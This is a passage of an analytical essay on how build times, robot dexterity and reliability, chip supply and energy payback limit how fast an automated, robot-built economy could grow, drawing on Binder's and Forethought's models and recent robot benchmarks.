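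Satellite images can show some of a data center's construction progress without the owner's help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as an independent check on what companies disclose. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, which is frequent enough to date when a field was cleared or a roof went on. They can't show whether electricians inside are working or waiting for a part.

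The owner of a campus with many nearly identical buildings could test directly how much working hours limit construction speed, by putting single-shift crews on some buildings and round-the-clock crews on others, with all materials on site before either group began. If the round-the-clock crews finished in a third of the time, working hours would be the main limit and Binder's range would look sound. If they saved only a few weeks, the builder should look instead at the order of the steps, the crowding and the tests.

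## Which delays robots can remove

Robots can do the moving, loading, joining and checking that people do now, and can keep working at night, but they can't make glue cure, cells divide or concrete harden any faster. The time a robot saves on a step therefore depends mainly on how much of that step is manual work.

### The share of a step that is handling

Let h be the share of a step's time that goes on handling, and let r be how many times faster than a person the robot does it. The rest of the step takes as long as before, so Amdahl's law applies again:

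speed-up of the step = 1 / (1 − h + h/r)

| Handling share | Robot half as fast as a person | Robot twice as fast | Instant robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, such as loading an oven for a long cure | 0.91 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 90%, such as bolting parts together | 0.53 | 1.82 | 10 |

A figure below 1 means the step takes longer. The top row shows why a faster pipetting arm saved only minutes in the protein example.

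The table compares working hours, though, and a slower robot may still finish on an earlier date. If an assembly job takes 60 hours, a person who starts on Monday morning and works eight-hour weekdays finishes on Wednesday of the following week. A robot working at half the speed needs 120 hours, but if it never stops, it finishes on Saturday morning of the first week.

Robots that work at night can save hours even on very short tasks. If a cure ends at 7 p.m. and unloading takes a person 20 minutes, someone who arrives at 8 a.m. finishes at 8:20. A robot that takes 40 minutes finishes at 7:40 the evening before. This saves more than 12 hours, even though the robot is slower and the cure takes just as long.

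Failures matter too. If a failed attempt does no damage and the robot can simply try again, then

tasks finished per week = hours worked × attempts per hour × share of attempts that succeed

Announcements about robots often give only one of these three numbers.

### How much of the work needs hands

In the fifth part of his series, Binder estimates how much of an automated industry's work needs a robot body. He starts with US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and adds his own estimates of what chips and robots cost. He then calculates which industries an economy would need if it kept today's methods, replaced all its workers with machines and aimed only to produce more machines. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate this economy, while consumer goods and most services nearly disappear.

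He then uses O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, to divide the remaining jobs into tasks. He weights each task by the number of people who do it and sorts the tasks by what it would take to automate them.

| Kind of task | Share of the work | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a distance | More than half | Software |
| Operating a machine, such as a crane or truck | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI at the controls |
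| Perception, such as reading a gauge or measuring a part | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Robots with arms |

Factory jobs make up half of the manual work, outdoor field work 32%, and maintenance and repair 18%. Binder expects factories to be the easiest to automate because their owners can redesign the building and the flow of parts to suit machines. He expects repairs to be the hardest because breakdowns are irregular and the faulty part is often in a cramped space designed for human hands.

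The percentages are rough, partly because they count tasks rather than hours, so a five-minute inspection can count as much as a task that fills the day. Binder and his collaborators decided which category each task belongs to. Binder writes that a rigorous answer for construction would grade every task from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he hasn't done this. He also assumes an AI that can do essentially all remote work, which today's agents can't.

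Tasks that robots cannot do can also add more to a project's length than their share of the labour suggests. Binder guesses that even a very capable AI would fail at a few percent of tasks if it had to automate everything with today's machines. Suppose a project has 100 tasks in sequence. Robots do 97 of them in an hour each, and the other three each need an electrician who can only come the next day. The robots' work takes about four days, and waiting for the electrician adds three. Keeping an electrician on site would remove nearly all of that delay, and Binder expects people to remain available for such jobs while the robot workforce grows.

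### Whether cruder hands are enough

The best-known doubter is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He has called humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks notes that researchers have worked on robot manipulation for more than 65 years. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

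Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to get around the problem by training models on videos of people using their hands. Brooks thinks the videos leave out the most important information, force and touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, according to Binder's summary of the argument. Brooks also disputes the companies' use of speech recognition as a precedent. Speech recognition improved enormously once models learned from large amounts of data, but engineers first processed the sound with methods that telephone companies had developed to preserve the sounds people need to hear in speech.

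Brooks isn't a neutral observer, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they don't have legs. One of his examples also soon became outdated. He cited 15 challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had set for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. According to Binder, the robotics company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months, using cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set harder challenges, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote. The demonstrations show that a robot can do these tasks without a human-like sense of touch, but not that it can do them reliably or quickly.

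Binder agrees that robot hands are far less capable than human ones, but he thinks most production doesn't need hands that good. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable, farm, weld and work in construction. People with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass. A machine doesn't have to grip a screwdriver, because an engineer can mount the tool directly on its arm.

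Designers can also remove the need for dexterity. A robot can lay down a bead of sealant where a worker would have fitted a peel-and-stick gasket. Pins can align two modules, and a repair robot can swap a whole module instead of reaching inside it. Brooks himself gives the example of shippers, who have moved towards soft packages partly because suction cups pick them up more easily and quickly.

This reply is convincing about whether robots can do the work, but less so about how long they will take. People who work with a hook or numb fingers are often slower, and Binder describes today's humanoids as slow and clumsy even at light housework. He also accepts that neither approach works well for some jobs. No machine routes a car's wiring harness from end to end, and fastening a hidden connector depends on touch.

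Brooks mainly criticises humanoids meant to do existing jobs in unchanged workplaces, while Binder mainly describes new factories built for robots. An agent replacing a pump in a 40-year-old plant faces the problem Brooks describes. If it can have the new pump installed on a standard frame with simple connectors, the next replacement will be much easier to automate.

### How reliable and how fast robots are in late 2026

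On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. DeepMind had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. A second model kept track of the whole job.

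The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind didn't publish how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. Readers therefore can't compare the robot's speed with a person's.

Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. If the figure applies to single brackets and a container holds 20, only 44% of containers would be right without a correction. If a pick takes ten seconds and each failure stops the robot until a person helps, the robot would run for about four minutes on average before stopping, making it nearly useless overnight. To have an even chance of getting through a 14-hour night without stopping, it could fail only about once in 7,300 picks. Alternatively, it could learn to notice a dropped bracket and pick it up again. Binder puts his hopes in this kind of recovery.

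In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, the new model was 20 to 30% faster than its predecessor, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Its reliability often improved much more. On one task, taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, the success rate rose from 29% to 75%. If the robot can retry, that cuts the expected number of attempts from about 3.4 to 1.3, which saves far more time than moving 30% faster.

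General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model could practise each of ten tasks five times and keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

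OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Results varied widely by task. Astra succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and every model always walked to its goal. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, a total of only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The score depends only on how an episode ends, so a slow success counts as much as a fast one.

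Tests on real robots are harder. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with physical robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use. The 30 minutes evidently include failed attempts, because Playground calculates that a model with a 90% success rate would need about three minutes "purely by failing less". One attempt must therefore already take about three minutes.

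Playground forecasts that 90% rate within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, but a rate of only about 25% at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster forecast extrapolates from three months of progress and depends heavily on two models released in November. But progress did speed up on five older benchmarks, where the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months, after rising only eight points in the previous year.

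Part of the delay in these tests is thinking time, because a language model may stop to study an image before each movement. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that one set-up in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum took an average of 32.5 minutes and about 17 decisions per run, or roughly two minutes per decision. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far its last movement had missed, the number of decisions doubled and the run took 58 minutes. All four language models in the contest were better than a dedicated robot model at following instructions but worse at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

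A common remedy is to have a large model plan while a smaller, faster one controls the arm. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra chooses each sub-goal, a robot model carries it out and a third model checks whether it is done. On tasks that require memory, such as finding an object after something has covered it, the system succeeded in 79% of episodes. It took about 81 seconds per episode and called Astra fewer than four times. The tasks differ from those in RoboColiseum, so the times aren't directly comparable, but fewer pauses for planning clearly help. Faster models should shorten the remaining pauses.

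### Robots that already work beside people

Few companies publish a direct comparison between a deployed robot and a person, and the available data mostly come from manufacturers and owners. In 2025 Figure's humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure reported about 1,250 hours of operation over 11 months, with a cycle time of 84 seconds per load. Those hours are about 16% of the 11 months. The robots also had to keep pace with a line they shared with other machines and people, so loading the parts in half the time wouldn't by itself have finished a car any sooner.

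According to press reports in 2015, a bricklaying robot called SAM could lay 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, compared with about 500 for a mason, though people still had to supply the bricks and tidy the joints. Bricklayers usually raise a wall by no more than about 1.5 metres a day, because fresh mortar squeezes out under too much weight. The robot can therefore shorten work on a long wall but may save no time on a short one that a mason already raises by the full 1.5 metres a day.

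In 2023, Amazon said that Sequoia, a warehouse system of robots and storage racks, could store incoming goods up to 75% faster and cut the time to process an order through the warehouse by up to 25%. Both figures are Amazon's own best cases, but the gap between them is what the handling-share calculation predicts when robots speed up only some of the steps.

Robots have long worked around the clock on tasks that hardly vary. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a FANUC plant near Mount Fuji where robots have assembled other robots 24 hours a day since 2001. Work that varies more has stayed manual for longer. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* mentions grinding excess metal off castings, which all come out slightly different, and taking apart electric-car batteries, whose designs vary between manufacturers. An agent's one-off project is more like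 these jobs than like FANUC's assembly line, so it can benefit from robots' long hours only if they can handle a task they haven't done many times before.

### Delays that robots add

A robot can't save any time until someone has chosen a gripper, fixed the arm in place, connected it to other machines, written its program and tested it. Suppose this set-up takes three weeks, or 504 hours, and the robot then saves two hours per batch. If the project has to wait for the set-up, the robot needs 252 batches to make up the lost time. If set-up takes one day, it needs 12. The project loses no time if a crew can set up the robot while the team is still waiting for materials.

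AI is already shortening the software part. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who weren't roboticists to make a robot dog perform a series of tasks, and the team without AI help got stuck trying to connect to it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, and the model was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the participants had completed. Moving a trained model to a different robot has also become quicker. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that one of its models can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. Neither result covers bolting down an arm, making a custom gripper or checking that the robot won't hurt anyone.

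Breakdowns also reduce the hours a robot works. If it runs for 200 hours between failures and each repair takes ten hours, it is available 95% of the time. If each repair also has to wait five days for a part, availability falls to about 61%. Keeping a spare part in stock would prevent most of that loss, just as spare supplies would have prevented SAMPLE's long stoppage.

Robots also take time to build. Unitree shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, and Binder reports that Figure and 1X have opened factories that can each make about 10,000 a year. One project can buy or rent a few, but there aren't yet enough to take over the building trades. Even if every robot replaced four workers by running day and night, a factory making 10,000 a year would need about ten years to replace the 417,000 workers in the earlier estimate for 100 gigawatts of data centres.

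### A field test that counts days

A robot can save wages, the measure most companies judge it by, without shortening a project. For example, a robot could halve the labour on the bracket from the first section, but the twelve-day lead time would barely change.

A test of project length could randomly assign 90 similar orders for assembled machines to three groups. People would handle one group on a normal day shift and another around the clock. Robots would handle the third around the clock, with whatever human help they needed. All three groups would have the same materials, machine tools and place in the queue.

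Timing would start when the workshop received the final drawings and stop when the customer accepted a working machine. It would include robot set-up, repairs, failed attempts and waits for a human helper. The researchers should also record how long each machine spent in handling, in queues and in processes such as curing. They should also record how much the robots would have to improve before they could run overnight without help.

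The round-the-clock human group separates the effect of the robots from the effect of longer hours. Suppose orders take an average of 20 days with day-shift workers, 9 with people working around the clock and 10 with robots. The robots would then have halved the project time, but only by working at night, and a company could have done slightly better by hiring more people. If the robot orders took 5 days instead, the robots would also be handling the work faster or leaving fewer gaps between steps. If all three groups took about 20 days, handling and working hours were not the main delay, and the workshop should look at its suppliers or curing times.

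## What build times do to the growth of an automated economy

If robots build a factory that makes more robots, each finished project increases the number that can start next. The growth rate of the whole stock of machines then becomes the important quantity. It is usually measured by the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots or factories takes to double. The rates below compound continuously, so a stock growing at a steady rate of g a year doubles in 0.69/g years. A rate of 0.69 therefore means that the stock doubles in a year, not that it grows by 69%.

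### Forethought's three stages

*The industrial explosion*, a May 2025 note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise output about tenfold but can't keep compounding, because people can only work so efficiently. In the second, robots and other machines do all physical work, including making more machines. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would copy itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make other machines. In the third, the machines shrink, eventually to the atomic scale, because small things are quicker to build.

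Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth of an automated economy to start later and go more slowly than the growth of AI's mental abilities. A company that has trained a model can run millions of copies of it at once, but even with a perfect robot design, building millions of robots would take years.

They estimate the first doubling time of the second stage in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their physical capital, so at that pace they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already have. Working day and night and following better instructions would shorten that time, while the time needed to build complex factories would lengthen it. The final estimate is a year or less.

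Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot factory's cost is spread over many years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, most factories are new, and their builders are in a hurry. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive human planning in robot production. They trust this method less than the first. A further weakness is that it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied.

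The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years, so even the starting speed would be much faster than recent growth. The argument that doubling times could fall to days or weeks depends on robots becoming easier to make. If making a robot takes half as much work, the growth rate doubles. In most industries, costs halve after total production has doubled one to ten times, and Davidson and Hadshar think one to five doublings is likely for robots.

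Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and so on. After about six years there would be 260,000 times as many robots, and their number would double every six days. Davidson and Hadshar base their limit on how fast animals multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that things with brains can multiply that fast. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, while a robot economy would have to start from ore and sunlight.

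The six-day figure also assumes that all improvements arrive on time, although Trammell's limit on parallel research could delay them. It excludes the time between making a part and putting the finished machine to work.

### How a delay slows growth

Binder has a simple model of that delay. Let K be the stock of machines, and suppose they produce new machines at a rate of a × K a year. If every new machine starts work immediately, the stock grows at the rate a. Now suppose that each one starts work only after a delay of τ years, because somebody has to ship it, install it and put a building around it. The machines that start work today were then produced by the stock that existed τ years ago:

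growth of K today = a × (K as it was τ years ago)

If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller τ years ago by a factor of e^(−gτ). Dividing both sides by today's K gives

g = a × e^(−gτ)

Since g appears on both sides, the easiest way to find it is to try values until the two sides match.

| Delay | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate if a = 8 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
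| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 8.0 | 1 month |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 3.4 | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 2.4 | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 1.6 | 5.2 months |

If machines could be built instantly, ten times the productivity would give ten times the growth, but with a one-year build time it gives only about 3.3 times. This is because construction of the machines that start work today began a year ago, when the economy was a fifth of its present size.

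Build times limit an economy's growth less strictly than they limit a single project. A factory that takes a year to build can't open in five months, but an economy in which every machine takes a year to build can still double every five months, because builders keep starting new machines and each batch is larger than the last.

The model also shows when building faster raises growth more than improving the machines does. With a = 0.8 and a one-year delay, doubling the machines' productivity raises growth from 0.49 to 0.75, while halving the delay raises it to 0.59. With a = 8 and the same delay, doubling productivity raises growth from 1.6 to 2.05, while halving the delay raises it to 2.4. The slower economy should therefore improve its machines first, while the faster one should start by shortening its construction times.

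With a three-month delay, the doubling time in the Forethought example would be about five weeks after six years of improvement, rather than six days, even if the improvements came on schedule.

The delay τ should be shorter than the construction time because builders use materials gradually. In a six-month project, the first steel is used six months before completion and the last fittings just before it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore sets τ to about half the construction time.

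### Growth rates from input-output tables

To find a, Binder uses input-output tables of purchases between industries. For example, in an invented economy with two industries, producing $1 of tools a year takes 30 cents of steel and 50 cents' worth of tools as equipment. Producing $1 of steel a year takes $1 worth of tools as equipment and nothing else. To make $100 of tools a year, the economy needs $30 of steel, so it needs $50 of equipment in the tool workshops and $30 in the steel mills, or $80 in all. If all the new tools become equipment, $80 of equipment produces $100 more each year, a growth rate of 1.25. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the rate falls to 1.15.

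This is the fastest rate the economy can sustain, and it requires the right mix of industries. An economy that made $60 of steel for every $100 of tools would have more steelmaking equipment than it needed.

Binder does the same calculation with US data from 2017 for 398 industries, plus two that he adds to supply robots and computing. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. That is good evidence for the method over five years in an economy that changed fairly slowly, but weaker evidence for using it on an economy whose workers are all new machines.

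The table below adds one cost at a time, with all plants on wartime staffing.

| Cost added | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

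The delays average six months for structures and one month for equipment. Under the rule that the average delay is half the construction time, six months corresponds to a building that takes a year, which is about how long above-ground construction took for the first buildings at Abilene. So this estimate doesn't assume that robots build at record speed. The delays reduce growth by about a sixth, much less than consumption does.

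Energy is a weaker part of the estimate. Binder doubles the equipment that mines and wells need, partly to allow for a switch away from fossil fuels. But when he models an economy that runs on solar panels and batteries at the costs expected for 2030, growth is only 0.45 a year before any delays, so the economy doubles in about 18 months. The headline doubling time of about a year therefore depends on continuing to burn fossil fuels.

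All these figures assume that robots use production methods designed for human workers. With redesigned methods, Binder's central estimate is that the economy would double every four to eight months, a growth rate between one and two per year. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Durability is hardly worth paying for in an economy that doubles every year, because for most of a machine's 30-year life the economy would be more than a thousand times larger than when the machine was built.

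Some older production methods would also speed up growth. Binder finds that the fastest possible growth rate of the US economy, if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Over those seven decades, companies replaced workers with equipment, which raises output per worker but requires more equipment per ton of steel. If robots are cheap, a mill with many robot workers and little other equipment can expand faster. Binder's model uses the cheapest method from several years between 1947 and 2017.

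These improvements are less certain than the 2017 figures. Removing offices is a fairly safe assumption, but Anthropic's Claude estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, without measurements to support the estimates. Someone would also have to redesign and test a 1947 steel mill before robots could build thousands of them.

### The first doubling takes longest

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. Machinery is about 1% of US output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy in Binder's analysis. Machinery and other industries that produce capital goods have to expand before the whole economy can double every year.

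Binder models this change industry by industry while keeping consumption at or above today's level. In his model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity grows slowest because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment. Everything uses electricity, so he treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows his results for an economy that invests up to half of its output.

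| Construction delay | First doubling of electricity | Second doubling takes another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

A one-year delay adds more than three years to the first doubling but less than one year to the second, probably because the first doubling includes several construction projects that have to happen in sequence. New machine tools equip new factories, which make turbines and transformers for new power plants. Later, all these industries grow at the same time.

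Construction times therefore matter most at the beginning, when builders have the least experience with automated construction. Binder's model starts with automation that already works well, so the real first doubling could take longer. It could also take less time if companies have expanded their machinery and power plants by then.

Investing much less would delay growth surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. The investment is 130 times smaller, but the wait only a little more than doubles because most of the growth comes from the robot economy itself.

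### The limit set by energy

Better technology could raise a, so the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for a limit that better technology can't remove. It takes energy to build a power system. The energy payback time is how long the system must run to produce that much energy. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. A solar-powered economy can't grow faster than its panels can pay for new panels:

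growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

Binder estimates that solar power built with today's methods takes 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, which limits growth to 0.64 a year, or one doubling about every 13 months. Most of the material in a panel is there to make it last for decades outdoors, so he designs a system that needs to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots unroll and staple to the ground, and its batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

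| What the calculation includes | Highest growth rate | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the power system | 35 | 7 days |
| Also the time to process materials | 29 | 9 days |
| Energy for the system and its factories | 20 | 13 days |
| Energy for the system and its factories, with all delays | 16 | 16 days |

The lag formula gives the second row, with a = 35 and an average delay of 2.4 days. The energy used to build factories matters because most factories in a fast-growing economy are new. A smelter that will last for years has so far made only a few weeks' worth of metal, so each ton accounts for a large share of the energy used to build it. Across his four designs, the limit stays between about ten days and a month, even if materials wait twelve days at every link in the supply chain.

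This is a limit on growth, not a forecast. Nobody has built the system, and one of its key parts, a two-layer solar cell made of perovskites, isn't yet produced at scale. The design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present power use. Growing from present use to that level would take about six weeks at one doubling every 16 days. After that, robots would have to extract iodine from seawater and use cells without caesium.

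Growth also depends on more than energy. In Binder's model of present technology without fossil-fuel limits, making energy free would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. He accepts that robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does, since their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics.

### Why the model has no queues

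Binder counts three months for a large transformer, although buyers now wait more than two years. Leaving out the time before the factory starts work is reasonable because that wait ties up no capital, and the steel and copper are still free for other uses. A half-finished wafer waiting between machines, however, has already used materials and machine time, and Binder's 90 days for chips include that wait.

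Binder can assume that transformer factories expand along with their customers in steady growth, but they may not during the first doubling. A finished data centre that stands idle for six months waiting for a transformer ties up its owner's capital just as six more months of construction would. Binder's transition model limits each industry to the capacity it has. But it divides the economy into only 71 industries and groups transformers with household appliances and batteries, so it wouldn't show a shortage of transformers alone.

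Delays might also grow with project size. Epoch AI puts the build time for a very large data centre at one to three years, compared with up to two years for a typical one. The longer delay matters to a company that wants one enormous site, but an economy can avoid it by building more factories of the same size.

### Whether chips would hold everything back

The most detailed industry-specific objection is *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory. The engineer imagines an AI that does all office work ten times as fast as people, and expects it to raise annual growth in advanced chip production from 14% to 17–18% over the next two or three years, even with capable humanoid robots. Production would then double in a little over four years instead of five.

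Robots would add little because advanced chip factories already run automatically except for repairs and maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and engineers need another year or two of production runs to get enough working chips from it. Above all, each factory needs EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The engineer estimates that ASML makes about 65 a year, although another passage gives the figure as 65 a quarter. Each machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and set up, and ASML's suppliers have slow processes of their own, such as grinding optics.

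In reply to a similar objection, Binder argued that chips are a small part of what an automated economy needs. In the fastest-growing economy he describes, data centres account for 0.5% of output and robots for 1.4%, so a shortage would justify spending far more on chips. His remedy for long lead times, running more production at once, would also help. If chip makers started building ten factories for every one they have, slow construction would delay the increase in chip production but wouldn't limit its size.

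The main disagreement is whether they could equip those factories. The seven to nine months needed to build each EUV machine don't limit how many ASML can assemble at once, but a shortage of lenses or trained suppliers does. The engineer calls the 20 to 30% increase in growth a guess, and would revise it if ASML went from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The estimate covers the first few years, while Binder's yearly doubling describes an economy that has already adjusted, so both could be right. Binder has said he hasn't investigated chips in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide a shortage.

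Binder's conclusion depends heavily on how much computing replaces a worker. He assumes that one server can do the work of more than a hundred people, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. In his results, making robots and chips ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though he writes that this wouldn't change growth significantly. He agrees that a thousandfold increase in cost could slow growth substantially, but he expects computing costs to keep falling.

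Better software could get more work out of existing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes AI improving software, then chip designs, then chip production, with a longer delay at each step. AI could still improve software and chip designs during a shortage of chip factories. Those improvements can let the same number of chips control more robots, although they can't do physical work such as assembling a pump.

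### Tasks that machines can't do

Many economists expect much slower growth because they think a few tasks will always, or for a long time, need people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. In their model, doing more of one task makes up only partly for doing less of another. A number called σ measures how well it does so, and they set it at 0.3 on a scale where 0 means not at all. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

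(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If machines take over all mental work, which makes up about a third of the economy, output rises by less than a fifth. If they take over 95% of all tasks, output rises about 3.6 times.

Binder gets a much larger number for a similar case. He says that if people still have to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining work. This is compatible with the formula's result, which assumes that people stay in their present jobs. If they all moved to the last 5% of tasks, 20 times as many people would be doing those tasks, and output could rise by a further factor of 20. The actual gain depends on how quickly people can learn the new work, such as an accountant learning to repair cranes, perhaps with AI giving instructions.

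In both accounts, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people get better at the remaining tasks, unless machines learn those too. Binder expects machines to learn them before the economy has grown 20-fold. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is only about 2.5% a year in 2075 if machines keep improving as they have across American business. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, provided that no essential task always needs people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

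Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than in the economists' fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Jones and Tonetti measure the whole economy, including services that people may always want from other people, while Binder counts only physical output. Two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of weak links, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport, would slow the growth of national income but not the production of robots. Another, rewiring a renovated building, could slow both. The growth of machines depends mainly on which tasks in mining, construction and repair still need people,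 and those are some of the jobs that current robots do worst.

A slow process isn't necessarily a weak link in this sense. Concrete takes days to harden however advanced the robots are, but builders can pour a thousand foundations at once. The hardening time is therefore a delay, and it slows growth according to the lag formula. A shortage of people who can connect the power is a weak link, because it limits how many buildings can open each year.

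### Possible growth and likely growth

Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to. As Vasco Grilo objected when reposting Moorhouse's interview, this is little evidence of how likely such growth is. The calculation doesn't predict when AI will be able to do the work, whether governments will allow it, or how much of the output people will reinvest.

Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, and he expects competition to push that share higher. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be about twice as large after two years. He similarly argues that if one country bans the robots, another will profit from them. These are good reasons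 to expect that somebody would eventually try to grow this fast, but they don't establish when that would happen or how fast any particular country would grow.

The model also assumes a planner who always invests in the right industries. Real investors make mistakes, but those alone wouldn't slow growth much. If a fifth of all investment were wasted, a would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, and with a six-month delay the doubling time would rise from 14 months to 17. Incomplete automation or a decision not to reinvest could slow growth far more.

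In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months of full automation, years before electricity does, so those industries would give early evidence. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work in them and output still rose by only a few percent a year, slow construction would probably not be the reason.
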